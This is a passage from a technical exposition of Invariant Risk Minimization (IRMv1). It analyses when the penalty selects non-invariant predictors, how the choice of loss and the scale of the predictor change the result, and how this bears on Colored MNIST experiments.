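At β = 0.1, each of the two agreeing inputs has probability 0.37 and each disagreeing input 0.13, so E_e[f²] and E_e[f · Y] are both 0.3663. At β = 0.2, both are 0.3603. The penalty is therefore zero up to the rounding of the outputs. The risks are 0.317 and 0.320, and their average of about 0.318 is slightly below the invariant predictor's 0.320, so IRMv1 at large λ would select the non-invariant predictor over the invariant one.

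This is not an isolated case. Any function of two bits can be written as

f = v0 + v1 · X1 + v2 · X2 + v3 · X1 · X2,

and the same steps as before turn zero penalty in two environments into the conditions

v0² + v1² + v2² + v3² = a · v1

2a · (v0 · v3 + v1 · v2) = v2

The average training risk is ½ · (1 − a · v1 − b · v2), so v0 and v3 do not affect it directly. Their only role is to make other values of v1 and v2 possible. Since 2|v0 · v3| is at most v0² + v3², suitable values of v0 and v3 exist exactly when

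v1² + v2² + |v2| · |1/a − 2v1| ≤ a · v1.

Near the invariant predictor, where v1 is close to a and v2 is small, this caps a · v1 at about a² − |v2| · |1/a − 2a|. Using a little of X2 therefore costs |1/a − 2a| per unit of v2 and gains b per unit. For positive a and b, some non-invariant predictor with zero penalty has a lower training risk than a · X1 if

b > |1/a − 2a|.

Following the edge of the permitted region further out shows that, conversely, no zero-penalty predictor beats a · X1 if b is at or below this value. The table compares this threshold with the one for f1.

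| α | a | b above which f1 beats a · X1 | b above which some predictor beats a · X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.709 | 0.689 |
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.423 | 0.350 |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | f1 does not exist | 0.029 |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | f1 does not exist | 0.467 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | f1 does not exist | 1 (out of reach) |

The failure is thus possible for every α between 0 and 0.25 if X2 is informative enough on average. At α = 0.15, just outside the published range, X2 only has to match the label more than about 51.5% of the time. With this α and the same β = 0.2 and 0.25 as before, the best zero-penalty predictor outputs 0.924 at (1, 1), −0.628 at (−1, −1), and ±0.554 where the features disagree. Its average training risk is 0.237, compared with 0.255 for the invariant predictor. At β = 0.9 its risk rises to 0.312, while the invariant predictor's stays at 0.255. ERM's risk there is 0.475, so the scalar constraint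 still helps, though it does not produce an invariant predictor.

In the main example, with α = 0.1 and b = 0.55, f1 still has the lowest training risk of all zero-penalty predictors when non-odd predictors are included. This holds once b exceeds 0.476, as it does for both pairs of environments described above. For b between 0.350 and 0.476, a non-odd predictor has the lowest training risk.

Classic Colored MNIST, the 2019 benchmark that made IRMv1 known, is at the edge of the table. Its labels disagree with the digit 25% of the time, so α = 0.25 and a = 0.5. An odd solution that uses colour would need v1 = 1/(2a) = 1. The first condition requires v1² + v2² = a · v1 = 0.5, but v1² is already 1, so no real v2 exists. Non-odd predictors with zero penalty do exist, but they could beat the invariant one only if b exceeded 1, which is impossible for a correlation. For squared loss, the scalar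 constraint and the exact objective therefore select the same predictor on the two-bit version of this benchmark, though they could differ if the label noise were a little lower.

### The path from ERM to f1

In practice λ is finite, and the solution moves from ERM at λ = 0 towards f1 as λ increases. Kamath and colleagues traced the odd stationary points of the objective along the way. For the main example, minimizing the IRMv1 objective over odd predictors gives:

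| λ | f(1, 1) | f(1, −1) | Training risk, sum of both environments | Risk at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| 1,000 | 0.946 | 0.396 | 0.312 | 0.328 |
| 10,000 | 0.955 | 0.308 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| λ → ∞ (f1) | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.318 | 0.382 |

Every increase in λ makes the predictor worse in the test environment. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted the outputs against λ. As λ grew, the output for X1 = 1 and X2 = −1 kept falling, which means the predictor relied more and more on X2. Responding to poor test results by strengthening the penalty would therefore move the predictor further from the invariant one.

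The values of λ in the table are large because the penalty is very small here. At the ERM solution, g_e is 0.0013 at β = 0.2 and −0.0013 at β = 0.25, so the squared derivatives sum to about 0.0000035. In the two-bit version of classic Colored MNIST, with β = 0.1 and 0.2, the derivatives at the ERM solution are ±0.042, about thirty times as large.

A stronger penalty does not push the solution from ERM towards a · X1, even though ERM has a nonzero penalty and a · X1 has none. The penalty first rises on the way from the ERM solution to a · X1 and only then falls to zero, whereas on the way to f1 it falls from the start. Among odd predictors, the objective has a separate local minimum near a · X1 only if λ is above roughly 5,700, and the objective is always higher there than near f1. Training that starts from ERM, as most published recipes recommend, begins on the f1 side of the rise in penalty.

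Starting at the invariant predictor does not help either, because a continuous family of non-odd predictors connects a · X1 to f1 around the ridge. The penalty is exactly zero along the whole path, and the average training risk falls steadily from 0.18 at a · X1 to 0.159 at f1. One predictor on the path outputs 0.9 at (1, 1), −0.9 at (−1, −1), 0.745 at (1, −1) and −0.255 at (−1, 1), and its average training risk is 0.165. At any λ, an optimizer that starts at the invariant predictor can therefore lower the IRMv1 objective continuously until it reaches f1.

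Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) observed this kind of drift in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*. They first trained a network on a version of Colored MNIST without the colour cue, so that it started out using only the digit. They then continued training on the coloured images with six methods, including IRMv1, each at the largest penalty weight in their search range. Test-environment accuracy fell from its starting value as the networks learned to use the colour. They suggest that spurious solutions may satisfy the constraints, as in the example of Kamath and colleagues, or that the penalties may be too weak to enforce them.

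Their benchmark was the classic one with α = 0.25, for which the two-bit calculation favours weak penalties as the explanation. At λ = 1,000, the IRMv1 minimum for squared loss is about 0.54 · X1 + 0.1 · X2, whereas the invariant predictor is 0.5 · X1. At λ = 10,000, the coefficient on X2 drops to about 0.01. Increasing λ therefore leads to invariance in this problem, but to f1 in the main example. The comparison is only suggestive, since a network trained on a finite set of images can depart from invariance in ways that two bits cannot represent.

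The four solutions also depend on the network receiving the features without noise. Jin and colleagues added Gaussian noise to both bits, with a different mean and variance in each training environment, and left the rest of the main example unchanged. Among linear predictors, only f = 0 then satisfies the scalar constraint. Over a wide range of λ, the IRMv1 solution relied on X2 even more than it did without noise, then jumped to f = 0 once λ passed about 2^25. Its risk there was 0.5 in every environment, so it was stable but had no predictive value.

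### Colored MNIST with less label noise

Digits and colours can replace the two bits. In classic Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues gave each image a preliminary label according to whether the digit was 0–4 or 5–9, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. The colour agrees with the final label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% at test. A model that uses only the digit can reach at most 75% accuracy. The variant based on the main example flips only 10% of the labels, which raises this limit to 90%.

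Kamath and colleagues ran their own Colored MNIST experiments with 100 repetitions, using both the original network architecture and a split one. With the original network, IRMv1 only matched ERM. This result is weaker than the two-bit calculation, in which the scalar constraint does worse than ERM at test, but in both cases the penalty gave no robustness to a reversal of the colour.

*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* compared the two versions of the dataset over 10 runs each. The figures are test accuracies in percent.

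| Method | Classic Colored MNIST | Variant with less label noise |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 | 73.3 |
| IRMv1 | 67.3 | 76.8 |
| Oracle network | 72.2 | 86.5 |
| Best possible | 75 | 90 |

IRMv1 gains about 50 points over ERM on the classic dataset, closing most of the gap to the oracle. On the variant, it gains 3.5 of a possible 13 points, and its results vary by 3.2 points between runs.

Part of the contrast comes from ERM itself. In the two-bit version of the classic task, ERM gives 0.29 · X1 + 0.60 · X2 and follows the colour whenever the features disagree, so its accuracy falls to 10% when the colour reverses. In the variant, ERM always follows the digit and should stay at 90%, but the networks fall well short of that. A likely reason is that they do not read the digit perfectly, and when a network is unsure of the shape, even a moderate weight on colour can decide the prediction. f1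 puts more weight on colour than ERM does, but in the two-bit model, where X1 is always legible, this would affect only the loss, not the accuracy. The 3.5-point gain is therefore not evidence that the networks found something more invariant than f1. It could equally come from a finite λ, early stopping or a penalty that never reached zero, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

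## How the choice of loss changes the result

All the two-bit calculations so far use half squared error. Switching to the logistic loss leaves exact invariance unchanged, but it changes which predictors have zero penalty.

### Losses that agree on exact invariance

Let μ = E_e[Y | φ = z] be the average label in environment e at feature value z, with labels −1 and +1. The best output at z is μ under half squared error and log((1 + μ)/(1 − μ)) under the logistic loss. The logistic output increases strictly with μ, so under either loss, two environments have the same best output exactly when they have the same average label. A representation that is exactly invariant under one loss is therefore exactly invariant under the other, as Kamath and colleagues prove, and only the classifier on top differs. In the two-bit example with α = 0.1, the predictor based on X1 is 0.8 · X1 under squared error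 and 2.197 · X1 under the logistic loss, and both correspond to a 90% probability that the label matches X1.

The argument extends to all losses that are strictly consistent for the mean, the class used in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026). For these losses, the mean is the only output with the lowest expected loss, whatever the distribution of labels. Squared error belongs to this class. For binary labels, so do the log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared error of a predicted probability. All of these losses define the same exactly invariant representations. The exponential loss e^(−Y·f) does too, because the output that minimizes its expected value is half the log-odds of the label, which rises strictly with the mean.

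Wu, Guo and colleagues (2020) state in *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* that this equivalence requires a loss whose optimum is the conditional label probability and a set of allowed classifiers large enough to contain it. IRMv1 violates the condition on the classifiers because it reduces w to a number, and absolute error, discussed below, violates the condition on the loss.

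Under the logistic loss, no classifier attains the lowest risk when a feature determines the label, as the animal's shape does in the cow example, because the best score is infinite. Kamath and colleagues therefore call a representation invariant if, for every ε > 0, a single classifier comes within ε of the lowest risk in every environment.

### Conditions on the margin

The squared, logistic and exponential losses all depend on f and Y only through the margin m = Y · f, which is positive when the prediction has the right sign. As functions of the margin they are ½(1 − m)², log(1 + e^(−m)) and e^(−m). For a loss ℓ(m), define

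h(m) = −m · ℓ'(m),

the rate at which the loss on an example falls as the output grows in proportion. Then g_e = −E_e[h(Y · f)], and a zero penalty means that h averages to zero in each environment.

For an odd predictor of two bits, write m1 = f(1, 1) and m2 = f(1, −1). The margin depends on which features match the label:

| X1 matches Y | X2 matches Y | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
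| yes | yes | (1 − α)(1 − β_e) | m1 |
| yes | no | (1 − α)β_e | m2 |
| no | yes | α(1 − β_e) | −m2 |
| no | no | αβ_e | −m1 |

Collecting the terms with 1 − β_e and those with β_e gives

−g_e = (1 − β_e) · [(1 − α)h(m1) + αh(−m2)] + β_e · [(1 − α)h(m2) + αh(−m1)].

As with squared loss, a zero at two different values of β_e forces both brackets to be zero:

(1 − α) · h(m1) + α · h(−m2) = 0

(1 − α) · h(m2) + α · h(−m1) = 0

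Setting m1 = m2 gives the null predictor and the exactly invariant one. A solution with m1 ≠ m2 uses X2. For half squared error, h(m) = m(1 − m), and at α = 0.1 the outputs found earlier, 0.9557 and 0.2943, satisfy the conditions.

### Logistic loss

Here h(m) = m/(1 + e^m), and h(−m) = −e^m · h(m). The conditions become

(1 − α) · h(m1) = α · e^(m2) · h(m2)

(1 − α) · h(m2) = α · e^(m1) · h(m1)

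If one output is zero, so is the other. Otherwise, multiplying the equations and cancelling h(m1) · h(m2) leaves e^(m1 + m2) = ((1 − α)/α)². With L = log((1 − α)/α), the score of the invariant predictor, this means m1 + m2 = 2L. Every odd solution except f = 0 therefore has the form

f = L · X1 + t · X2,

with m1 = L + t and m2 = L − t. Substituting this into either condition and simplifying gives

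t = a · L · tanh(t/2), where a = 1 − 2α as before.

The solution t = 0 is the invariant predictor. For positive t, the right-hand side starts with slope aL/2 and then flattens, so it meets the line t again only if aL > 2.

At α = 0.05, L is 2.944 and aL is 2.65, so a second solution exists, at t = 2.04. It outputs 4.98 when the features agree and 0.90 when they disagree, while the invariant predictor outputs 2.94 in both cases. Kamath and colleagues found the same values numerically. The table gives the logistic risks, with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 as the training environments.

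| Predictor | Scores (agree; disagree) | Risk at β = 0.1 | Risk at β = 0.2 | Risk at β = 0.9 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 4.68; 1.21 | 0.122 | 0.162 | 0.442 |
| Invariant | 2.94; 2.94 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
| Solution with t = 2.04 | 4.98; 0.90 | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.522 |
| f = 0 | 0; 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The pattern is the same as under squared loss. The non-invariant solution has a much lower training risk than the invariant predictor, so it has a lower IRMv1 objective at every λ, but it does worse than ERM when the colour relation reverses.

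In an environment with a given β, the best predictor is L · X1 + log((1 − β)/β) · X2. All the predictors in the table except f = 0 therefore put a weight of 2.94 on X1. They differ only in their weight on X2, which is 1.73 for ERM and 2.04 for the zero-penalty solution. A weight of 2.04 is optimal when β ≈ 0.115. In every other environment the predictor is miscalibrated, but multiplying its scores by a constant would not help.

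For the logistic loss, the role of the risk term is easy to describe. With labels T in {0, 1}, g_e = 0 means that E_e[T · f] = E_e[σ(f) · f]. Substituting this into the risk gives

R_e(f) = E_e[log(1 + e^f) − f · σ(f)],

which is the average entropy of the predicted probabilities, a measure of how uncertain they are. Among predictors with zero penalty, IRMv1 therefore selects the one with the most confident predictions on the training inputs. The solution at α = 0.05 predicts probabilities of 0.993 where the features agree and 0.712 where they disagree. At β = 0.1 the features agree in 86% of cases, so the high confidence there more than makes up for the uncertainty elsewhere.

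Kamath and colleagues report that IRMv1 fails under the logistic loss for α below 0.077. The condition aL > 2 gives a slightly higher limit of about 0.0832. At α = 0.08, which lies between the two limits, outputs of 3.00 and 1.88 satisfy both margin conditions. The main example uses α = 0.1, which is above both limits. There aL is 1.76, so the only odd predictors with zero logistic penalty are f = 0 and 2.197 · X1. The data that make IRMv1 fail under squared loss therefore yield no odd counterexample under the logistic loss.

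### Exponential loss

With the exponential loss, h(m) = m · e^(−m), and the conditions are

(1 − α) · m1 · e^(−m1) = α · m2 · e^(m2)

(1 − α) · m2 · e^(−m2) = α · m1 · e^(m1)

Again, neither output can be zero alone. If both are nonzero, each equation can be solved for (1 − α)/α:

(1 − α)/α = (m2/m1) · e^(m1 + m2) = (m1/m2) · e^(m1 + m2).

Therefore m1² = m2². The case m1 = −m2 would make (1 − α)/α equal to −1, which is impossible, so m1 = m2 = L/2. No value of α gives an odd counterexample.

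A single quantity accounts for the difference between the three losses. Start from the invariant predictor, whose output is m*, then raise m1 and lower m2 by a small amount t. The left-hand sides of the two margin conditions change by S · t and −S · t, where

S = (1 − α) · h'(m*) + α · h'(−m*).

| Loss | Invariant output m* | S | Odd solutions that use X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half squared error | a | 1 − 2a² | α below 0.1464 |
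| Logistic | L | α(1 − α)(2 − aL) | α below 0.0832 |
| Exponential | L/2 | 2√(α(1 − α)) | none |

The same ranges also apply when mirrored around α = ½. For squared and logistic loss, the extra solutions exist exactly when S is negative. They split off from the invariant predictor at the value of α where S is zero, and there the predictor can use a little of X2 without changing the penalty to first order. For the exponential loss, S is positive for every α strictly between 0 and 1.

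### Predictors that are not odd

The cutoffs in the table cover only odd predictors. Under squared loss, non-odd predictors extended the failure well beyond α = 0.1464, so leaving them out matters for the other losses too.

For the exponential loss they do produce counterexamples. Take α = 0.01 with β = 0.1 and β = 0.2. The invariant predictor is 2.298 · X1, with a risk of 0.1990 in every environment. Compare it with

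f(1, 1) = 2.348, f(−1, −1) = −2.348, f(1, −1) = 2.577, f(−1, 1) = −1.777.

Up to rounding, this predictor has zero penalty at every β. Its risks in the two training environments are 0.1936 and 0.1972, both below the invariant predictor's. At β = 0.9, its test risk is 0.2224, only 12% above the invariant predictor's. Expanding the two conditions around the invariant predictor shows that such examples exist whenever the average b of the training correlations exceeds 2/L. This requires α below about 0.119 and a colour that predicts the label well. At α = 0.1, b must exceed 0.91, but it is only 0.55 in the main example.

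The same expansion is more favourable to the logistic loss. Let d1 be half the difference between the absolute outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and d2 the same for the inputs where the features disagree. Away from the cutoff, small changes that keep the penalty at zero raise the average risk by about

¼ · α(1 − α) · [(1 − ab) · d1² + (1 + ab) · d2²].

This is always positive, so the invariant predictor has the lowest risk among nearby zero-penalty predictors. Squared loss lacks this property, as the earlier threshold of b = 0.35 at α = 0.1 shows. The expansion does not rule out a better non-odd predictor far from the invariant one, so it does not establish that the logistic loss is safe at α = 0.1.

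For non-odd predictors, even the coding of the labels matters. Squared error on labels in {0, 1}, with predicted probability p = (1 + f)/2, is the same loss as squared error on labels in {−1, +1}, apart from a constant factor. But multiplying p by a constant moves the prediction towards 0, whereas multiplying f by a constant moves it towards a probability of ½. In the two-bit problem, the penalty under the {0, 1} coding is zero when

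E_e[f] + E_e[f²] − E_e[f · Y] = 0.

E_e[f] is zero for odd predictors such as f1, so f1 still passes the penalty's test. Exact invariance does not depend on the coding, but the non-odd predictor described earlier for α = 0.2 passes the penalty's test under one coding and fails it under the other, because its outputs average 0.13 at β = 0.1.

### Experiments with both losses

Kamath and colleagues ran their Colored MNIST experiments with both losses. They also swapped the features' roles, so that colour had a fixed relation to the label and the digit's relation to it varied. This swap doesn't change the two-bit model, but a network learns colour much more easily than shape.

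With squared loss, the split network, which processes the greyscale digit and the colour in separate branches, showed the failure of IRMv1 most clearly when colour was the invariant feature. With logistic loss the failure was generally harder to see, but it was still clearer when colour was invariant than when the digit was. This fits the calculation, in which the failure requires cleaner labels with logistic loss than with squared loss.

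These runs are weak evidence for that explanation, however. Each run used a λ drawn at random between 100 and 1,000,000, after an initial phase with λ = 1, and stopped after 501 steps. A given λ does not impose the same constraint under both losses, partly because the logistic g_e becomes very small for very confident predictors. A more direct test would compare the losses at label noise between 8.3% and 14.6%, where odd counterexamples exist for squared loss but not for logistic loss.

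### Losses whose optimum is not the mean

The conditional median minimizes expected absolute error, |f − Y|, so a common best classifier exists when the medians agree across environments. Suppose that at some feature value the labels in one environment are 0 in 60% of cases and 10 in the rest, while in another environment they are always 4. The means are both 4, but the medians are 0 and 4, so the environments share a best output at that value under squared error but not under absolute error. If the second environment instead has labels of 0 in 60% of cases and 20 in the rest, the medians are both 0 but the means are 4 and 8, so they share a best output only under absolute error.

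*Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments* (Fu and Jiang, 2026) develops this kind of invariance for linear models at any quantile, including the median. Its method classifies a variable as spurious if it is related to whether the label lies above or below the prediction, whereas methods based on the mean use the variable's covariance with the size of the error. The quantile version can therefore detect spurious variables that the mean version misses. Its invariant coefficients also minimize the worst quantile risk over all distributions that preserve the conditional quantile.

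With binary labels, changing the loss can make the exact objective select the spurious feature. Wu and colleagues show this for the 0–1 loss, which counts wrong predictions and is minimised by predicting the more common label. In classic Colored MNIST, when digit and colour point to different labels, the colour is right with probability 3/4 in one training environment and 4/7 in the other. When they point to the same label, that label is also the more common one. Predicting the label from the colour is therefore optimal in both environments, even among functions that see both features, so it satisfies the invariance constraint. Wu and colleagues prove that every solution of the exact objective makes these predictions, which are mostly wrong at test, where the relation between colour and label is reversed.

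Absolute error with labels −1 and +1 gives the same result. The expected error of an output v between −1 and 1 is 1 − v · E_e[Y | φ], so the best v is the more common label. In the main two-bit example, X1 always indicates the more common label, so the exact objective selects X1. Under these losses, both problems have a rule that is optimal on the full input in every training environment, so the constraint does not exclude any ERM solution.

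IRMv1 behaves differently again. Under the 0–1 loss, multiplying f by a positive number never changes a prediction, so g_e is zero for every predictor and the penalty has no effect. Under absolute error with binary labels, a predictor whose outputs lie strictly between −1 and 1 has

R_e(f) = 1 − E_e[f · Y] and g_e = −E_e[f · Y],

so the penalty grows as the predictor improves. At f = X1, the solution of the exact objective in the main example, the risk has a kink. Its slope in w is −0.8 just below w = 1 and 1 just above, so the multiplier is optimal but g_e does not exist.

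For labels with a continuous distribution the derivative does exist:

g_e = E_e[f · (2 · P_e(Y ≤ f | f) − 1)].

Exact invariance requires the probability in this formula to be ½ at every output, while the scalar constraint requires only the weighted average to be zero. Fu and Jiang smooth the loss to make it differentiable, then impose one such constraint for each variable the model uses. This is stricter than a single equation per environment, but they note that it does not generally imply an invariant conditional quantile.

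## How the scale of the predictor changes the penalty

How strongly a given λ constrains training depends on the loss and on the size of f's outputs. Under half squared error, an exact formula relates the penalty to the size of f and the excess risk.

### The penalty as a multiple of the excess risk

Write w* for the multiplier of f with the lowest risk in environment e, which is E_e[f · Y] / E_e[f²]. Substituting E_e[f · Y] = w* · E_e[f²] into g_e = E_e[f²] − E_e[f · Y] gives

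g_e = (1 − w*) · E_e[f²].

As a function of w, the risk R_e(w · f) is a parabola with its lowest point at w* and second derivative E_e[f²]. Changing the multiplier from 1 to w* therefore lowers the risk by

Δ_e = ½ · (1 − w*)² · E_e[f²].

This Δ_e is the part of the excess risk that rescaling f would remove. Squaring g_e and comparing the two expressions gives

g_e² = 2 · E_e[f²] · Δ_e.

The penalty is the removable excess risk multiplied by twice the mean squared output. If rescaling would lower the risk of two predictors by the same amount, but one has outputs ten times as large as the other's, its penalty is a hundred times as large.

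Half squared error has units of Y², and so does g_e, so g_e² has units of Y⁴. For the penalty to be added to the risk, λ must have units of 1/Y². The same value of λ therefore gives the penalty a different weight relative to the risk when house prices are measured in dollars rather than thousands of dollars.

The factor E_e[f²] also differs between environments. In the linear example, f = 2 · X1 is wrong by the same factor in every environment. Rescaling it would lower the risk by 5 at s = 10 and by 10 at s = 20, but the penalties are 400 and 1,600. The second environment has twice the excess risk and four times the penalty because its inputs are larger.

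The formula measures only the error that rescaling the predictor can remove. For the two-bit predictor f1, Δ_e is zero, but the full excess risk is not. The scale of f therefore adds a second distortion to the one described earlier.

### When copying the spurious feature has the lower objective

In the linear example, the predictor f = X2 copies the spurious feature. Its error X2 − Y is noise with variance 1, so its risk is ½ in every environment. Its derivative g_e is also the same in every environment, since E_e[X2²] − E_e[X2 · Y] = (2s + 1) − 2s = 1.

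| | s = 10 | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of X1 | 5 | 10 |
| Risk of X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared output of X2 | 21 | 41 |
| Δ_e of X2 | 0.0238 | 0.0122 |
| g_e² of X2 | 1 | 1 |

Rescaling X2 would help about twice as much in the first environment as in the second, but the mean squared output is about half as large in the first, so the two penalties are equal.

X2 has a total risk of 1 and an IRMv1 objective of 1 + 2λ. The causal predictor X1 has a total risk of 15 and zero penalty, so its objective is 15. X2 therefore has the lower objective whenever λ is below 7.

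Measuring X1, X2 and Y in units ten times larger divides their values by 10, the risks by 100 and the squared derivatives by 10,000. The difference in risk is then 0.14 and the penalty of X2 is 0.0002, so X2 has the lower objective for every λ below 700, even though only the units have changed.

More generally, multiplying all the variables by k changes the threshold to 7/k². Dividing them by the standard deviation of the pooled labels, which is about 5.5, gives a threshold of 210. Removing the ½ from the loss doubles the risks and quadruples the squared derivatives, so the threshold drops to 3.5.

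These thresholds compare only two predictors, and passing them does not make X1 the solution. The linear predictor that minimizes the IRMv1 objective moves towards X1 much more slowly:

| λ | λ with the same effect in units ten times larger | Coefficient on X1 | Coefficient on X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 7 | 700 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
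| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

At λ = 7, where X1 and X2 tie, the minimizer still has a weight of 0.87 on X2. Even at λ = 100,000, the value in the 2019 paper's sample code, the weight on X2 is 0.07. If a new environment fixes X2 at one million, as in the earlier intervention, the prediction is about 69,000.

The slow progress comes from how cheap a small amount of X2 is. Recall that g_e = s · A(v) + v2², where v2 is the coefficient on X2 and the other coefficient can adjust A. For any given v2, the smallest penalty comes from choosing A = −0.06 · v2². The derivatives are then 0.4 · v2² at s = 10 and −0.2 · v2² at s = 20, and their squares add up to 0.2 · v2⁴. Near the invariant predictor, the total risk falls by about 30 for each unit of v2. The benefit of a little X2 is therefore proportional to v2 and the cost to its fourth power. Balancing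 the two gives

v2 ≈ (37.5/λ)^(1/3)

for large λ. Making the coefficient ten times smaller requires a λ a thousand times larger.

### Why the dummy classifier is a fixed number

IRMv1 could in principle train the classifier w along with the representation. The predictor f = X2 can then be written as w · φ, with φ = γ · X2 and w = 1/γ. The predictor and its risk do not depend on γ, but the derivative of the risk with respect to w does. This derivative is E_e[(f − Y) · φ], which is γ times its value for φ = X2, so the squared derivative is γ² in each environment. With γ = 0.001 and λ = 100,000, the penalty term adds 0.2 to the objective. With w fixed at 1, it adds 200,000.

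Fixing w prevents this rescaling, and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* cites the ambiguity in scale as one motivation for the form of IRMv1.

The choice of 1 is a convention. Suppose that training fixes the classifier at some other non-zero number c. The representation that yields the predictor f is then f/c, and the derivative with respect to w at w = c is

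E_e[(f − Y) · f/c] = g_e/c.

With the classifier fixed at c, the penalty is g_e²/c², so the objective is the IRMv1 objective with λ divided by c². Fixing the classifier at 10 with λ = 100 therefore gives the same ranking of predictors as fixing it at 1 with λ = 1. The value of c doesn't affect the hard constraint, which requires g_e to be zero. Kamath and colleagues rely on this when they multiply any scalar classifier into φ and write the predictor as 1 · φ.

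Fixing w determines how f splits into two factors but does not affect the size of f, which is why the thresholds of 7 and 700 both hold with w = 1.

An experiment in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (Xiao and Madhyastha, 2021) suggests that scale can reverse which of IRMv1 and ERM performs better. The task was a regression in which X1 is a cause of Y and X2 is an effect, as in the linear example, but each has ten dimensions. Earlier work had often set the true coefficients to 1. Xiao and Madhyastha instead drew them from Gaussian distributions centred on zero, once with a scale parameter of 0.35 and once with 0.1. They compared the methods in four settings that varied the noise and whether there was a hidden common cause. IRMv1 beat ERM in all four settings with the larger weights and lost in all four with the smaller ones.

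They suggest that IRMv1 does well when the true coefficients are close to the dummy vector of ones. The algebra above does not support this, because the dummy classifier multiplies the whole output, and replacing 1 by another number only changes λ. Two other explanations fit their results. Smaller weights shrink E_e[f²], which reduces the effect of a given λ, and their paper mentions a poorly tuned λ as a possible cause. Smaller weights also make X2 a noisier copy of Y, so X2 is less useful to ERM. The experiment changed both the scale and the noisiness of X2 at once. A cleaner test would multiply every variable by the same constant, which leaves ERM's solution unchanged and affects IRMv1 only through λ.

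### A representation that still contains the spurious feature

With several features, each feature can be scaled separately. Arjovsky and colleagues compared their two early penalties on an example of this, the representation φ = (X1, c · X2) with the classifier w = (1, 0). The predictor is X1 for every c, but the representation still contains the spurious feature X2 unless c = 0. The first penalty is the squared distance from w to the best linear classifier for environment e. The second, the violation of the normal equations, is the squared length of E_e[φφᵀ]w − E_e[φ · Y], the gradient of half the squared error with respect to w.

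The gradient is easy to compute here:

E_e[φ · (X1 − Y)] = (s − s, c·s − 2c·s) = (0, −c·s).

Its squared length is c² · s². The excess risk behaves differently. For any c ≠ 0, a classifier can undo the factor c and reach the risk of the regression on both features, so the excess risk is

s/2 − s/(2(s + 1)) = s²/(2(s + 1)),

which does not depend on c. It is 4.55 at s = 10 and 9.52 at s = 20. The table gives the three quantities at s = 10.

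| c | Squared distance to the best classifier | Squared gradient | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 | 4.55 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 | 4.55 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 | 4.55 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 | 4.55 |

The squared gradient varies by a factor of a million between c = 0.01 and c = 10, while the risk at stake stays the same. A representation that contains a scaled-down copy of X2 has almost no penalty, yet a linear classifier recovers the feature from it as well as from a larger copy.

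The distance penalty fails in the opposite way. The best classifier at a given s is (1/(s + 1), s/(c · (s + 1))), so the squared distance from (1, 0) is

(s/(s + 1))² · (1 + 1/c²).

As c grows, the second term in the bracket vanishes and the first remains, so this penalty approaches (s/(s + 1))², which is about 0.83 at s = 10 and 0.91 at s = 20. Arjovsky and colleagues incorrectly state that it approaches zero, and the thesis *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* repeats the claim. Their argument against the distance penalty, that gradient steps cannot reach the solution c = 0, does not depend on this error. They also report that strongly regularizing the regression did not fix this problem.

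Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization*, trace these differences to a single matrix, though they too repeat the mistaken limit. Let G = E_e[φφᵀ], the Gram matrix of the features, and let d be the difference between w and the best linear classifier in environment e. For half squared error, the three columns of the table are

- squared distance: dᵀd
- squared gradient: dᵀG²d
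- excess risk: ½ · dᵀGd

The excess risk contains G once, which places it between the other two. Rescaling the features and adjusting the classifier to match changes the other two but not the excess risk, because the risk depends only on the predictor.

The squared gradient is therefore between 2 · μ_min and 2 · μ_max times the excess risk, where μ_min and μ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of G. (The published version, for a loss without the ½, omits a factor of 4.) With a single feature, G is the number E_e[f²], so the two bounds coincide and give the formula g_e² = 2 · E_e[f²] · Δ_e from above. With two features, the bounds can be far apart. At s = 10 and c = 0.01, the eigenvalues are about 10 and 0.0011, and the squared gradient is almost exactly at the lower bound, 2 · 0.0011 · 4.55 = 0.01. Khezeli and colleagues show that the ratio of the eigenvalues grows without limit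 both as c approaches zero and as it goes to infinity. The section "What changes to the penalty do in these examples" covers their alternative penalty, which uses the excess risk directly.

### An invariant predictor on a representation that is not invariant

The example (X1, c · X2) also shows that a predictor can be invariant even when the representation it uses is not. When c ≠ 0, no classifier is optimal on this representation in both environments, so it is not invariant. The predictor X1 is still exactly invariant, because it also arises from the representation φ = X1.

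IRMv1 evaluates only the predictor, which here is X1, so g_e is zero for every c. The penalty of c² · s² appears only if one takes the gradient with respect to a classifier on both features.

The difference does not affect the trained network's predictions, since its output ignores X2, but it matters if someone reuses the layers below the output. Suppose a network trained with IRMv1 has zero penalty on its output, but its last hidden layer holds X1 and a faint copy of X2. If an engineer keeps this layer and refits the output weights by least squares on the old training data, the refitted model will use X2, because doing so lowers the risk by 4.55 at s = 10 and by 9.52 at s = 20.

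### Small outputs: strength instead of variation

Many networks produce outputs close to zero at the start of training. To see what the penalty measures there, take a fixed function h of the inputs and let f = β · h for a small number β. For half squared error,

g_e² = (β² · E_e[h²] − β · E_e[h · Y])².

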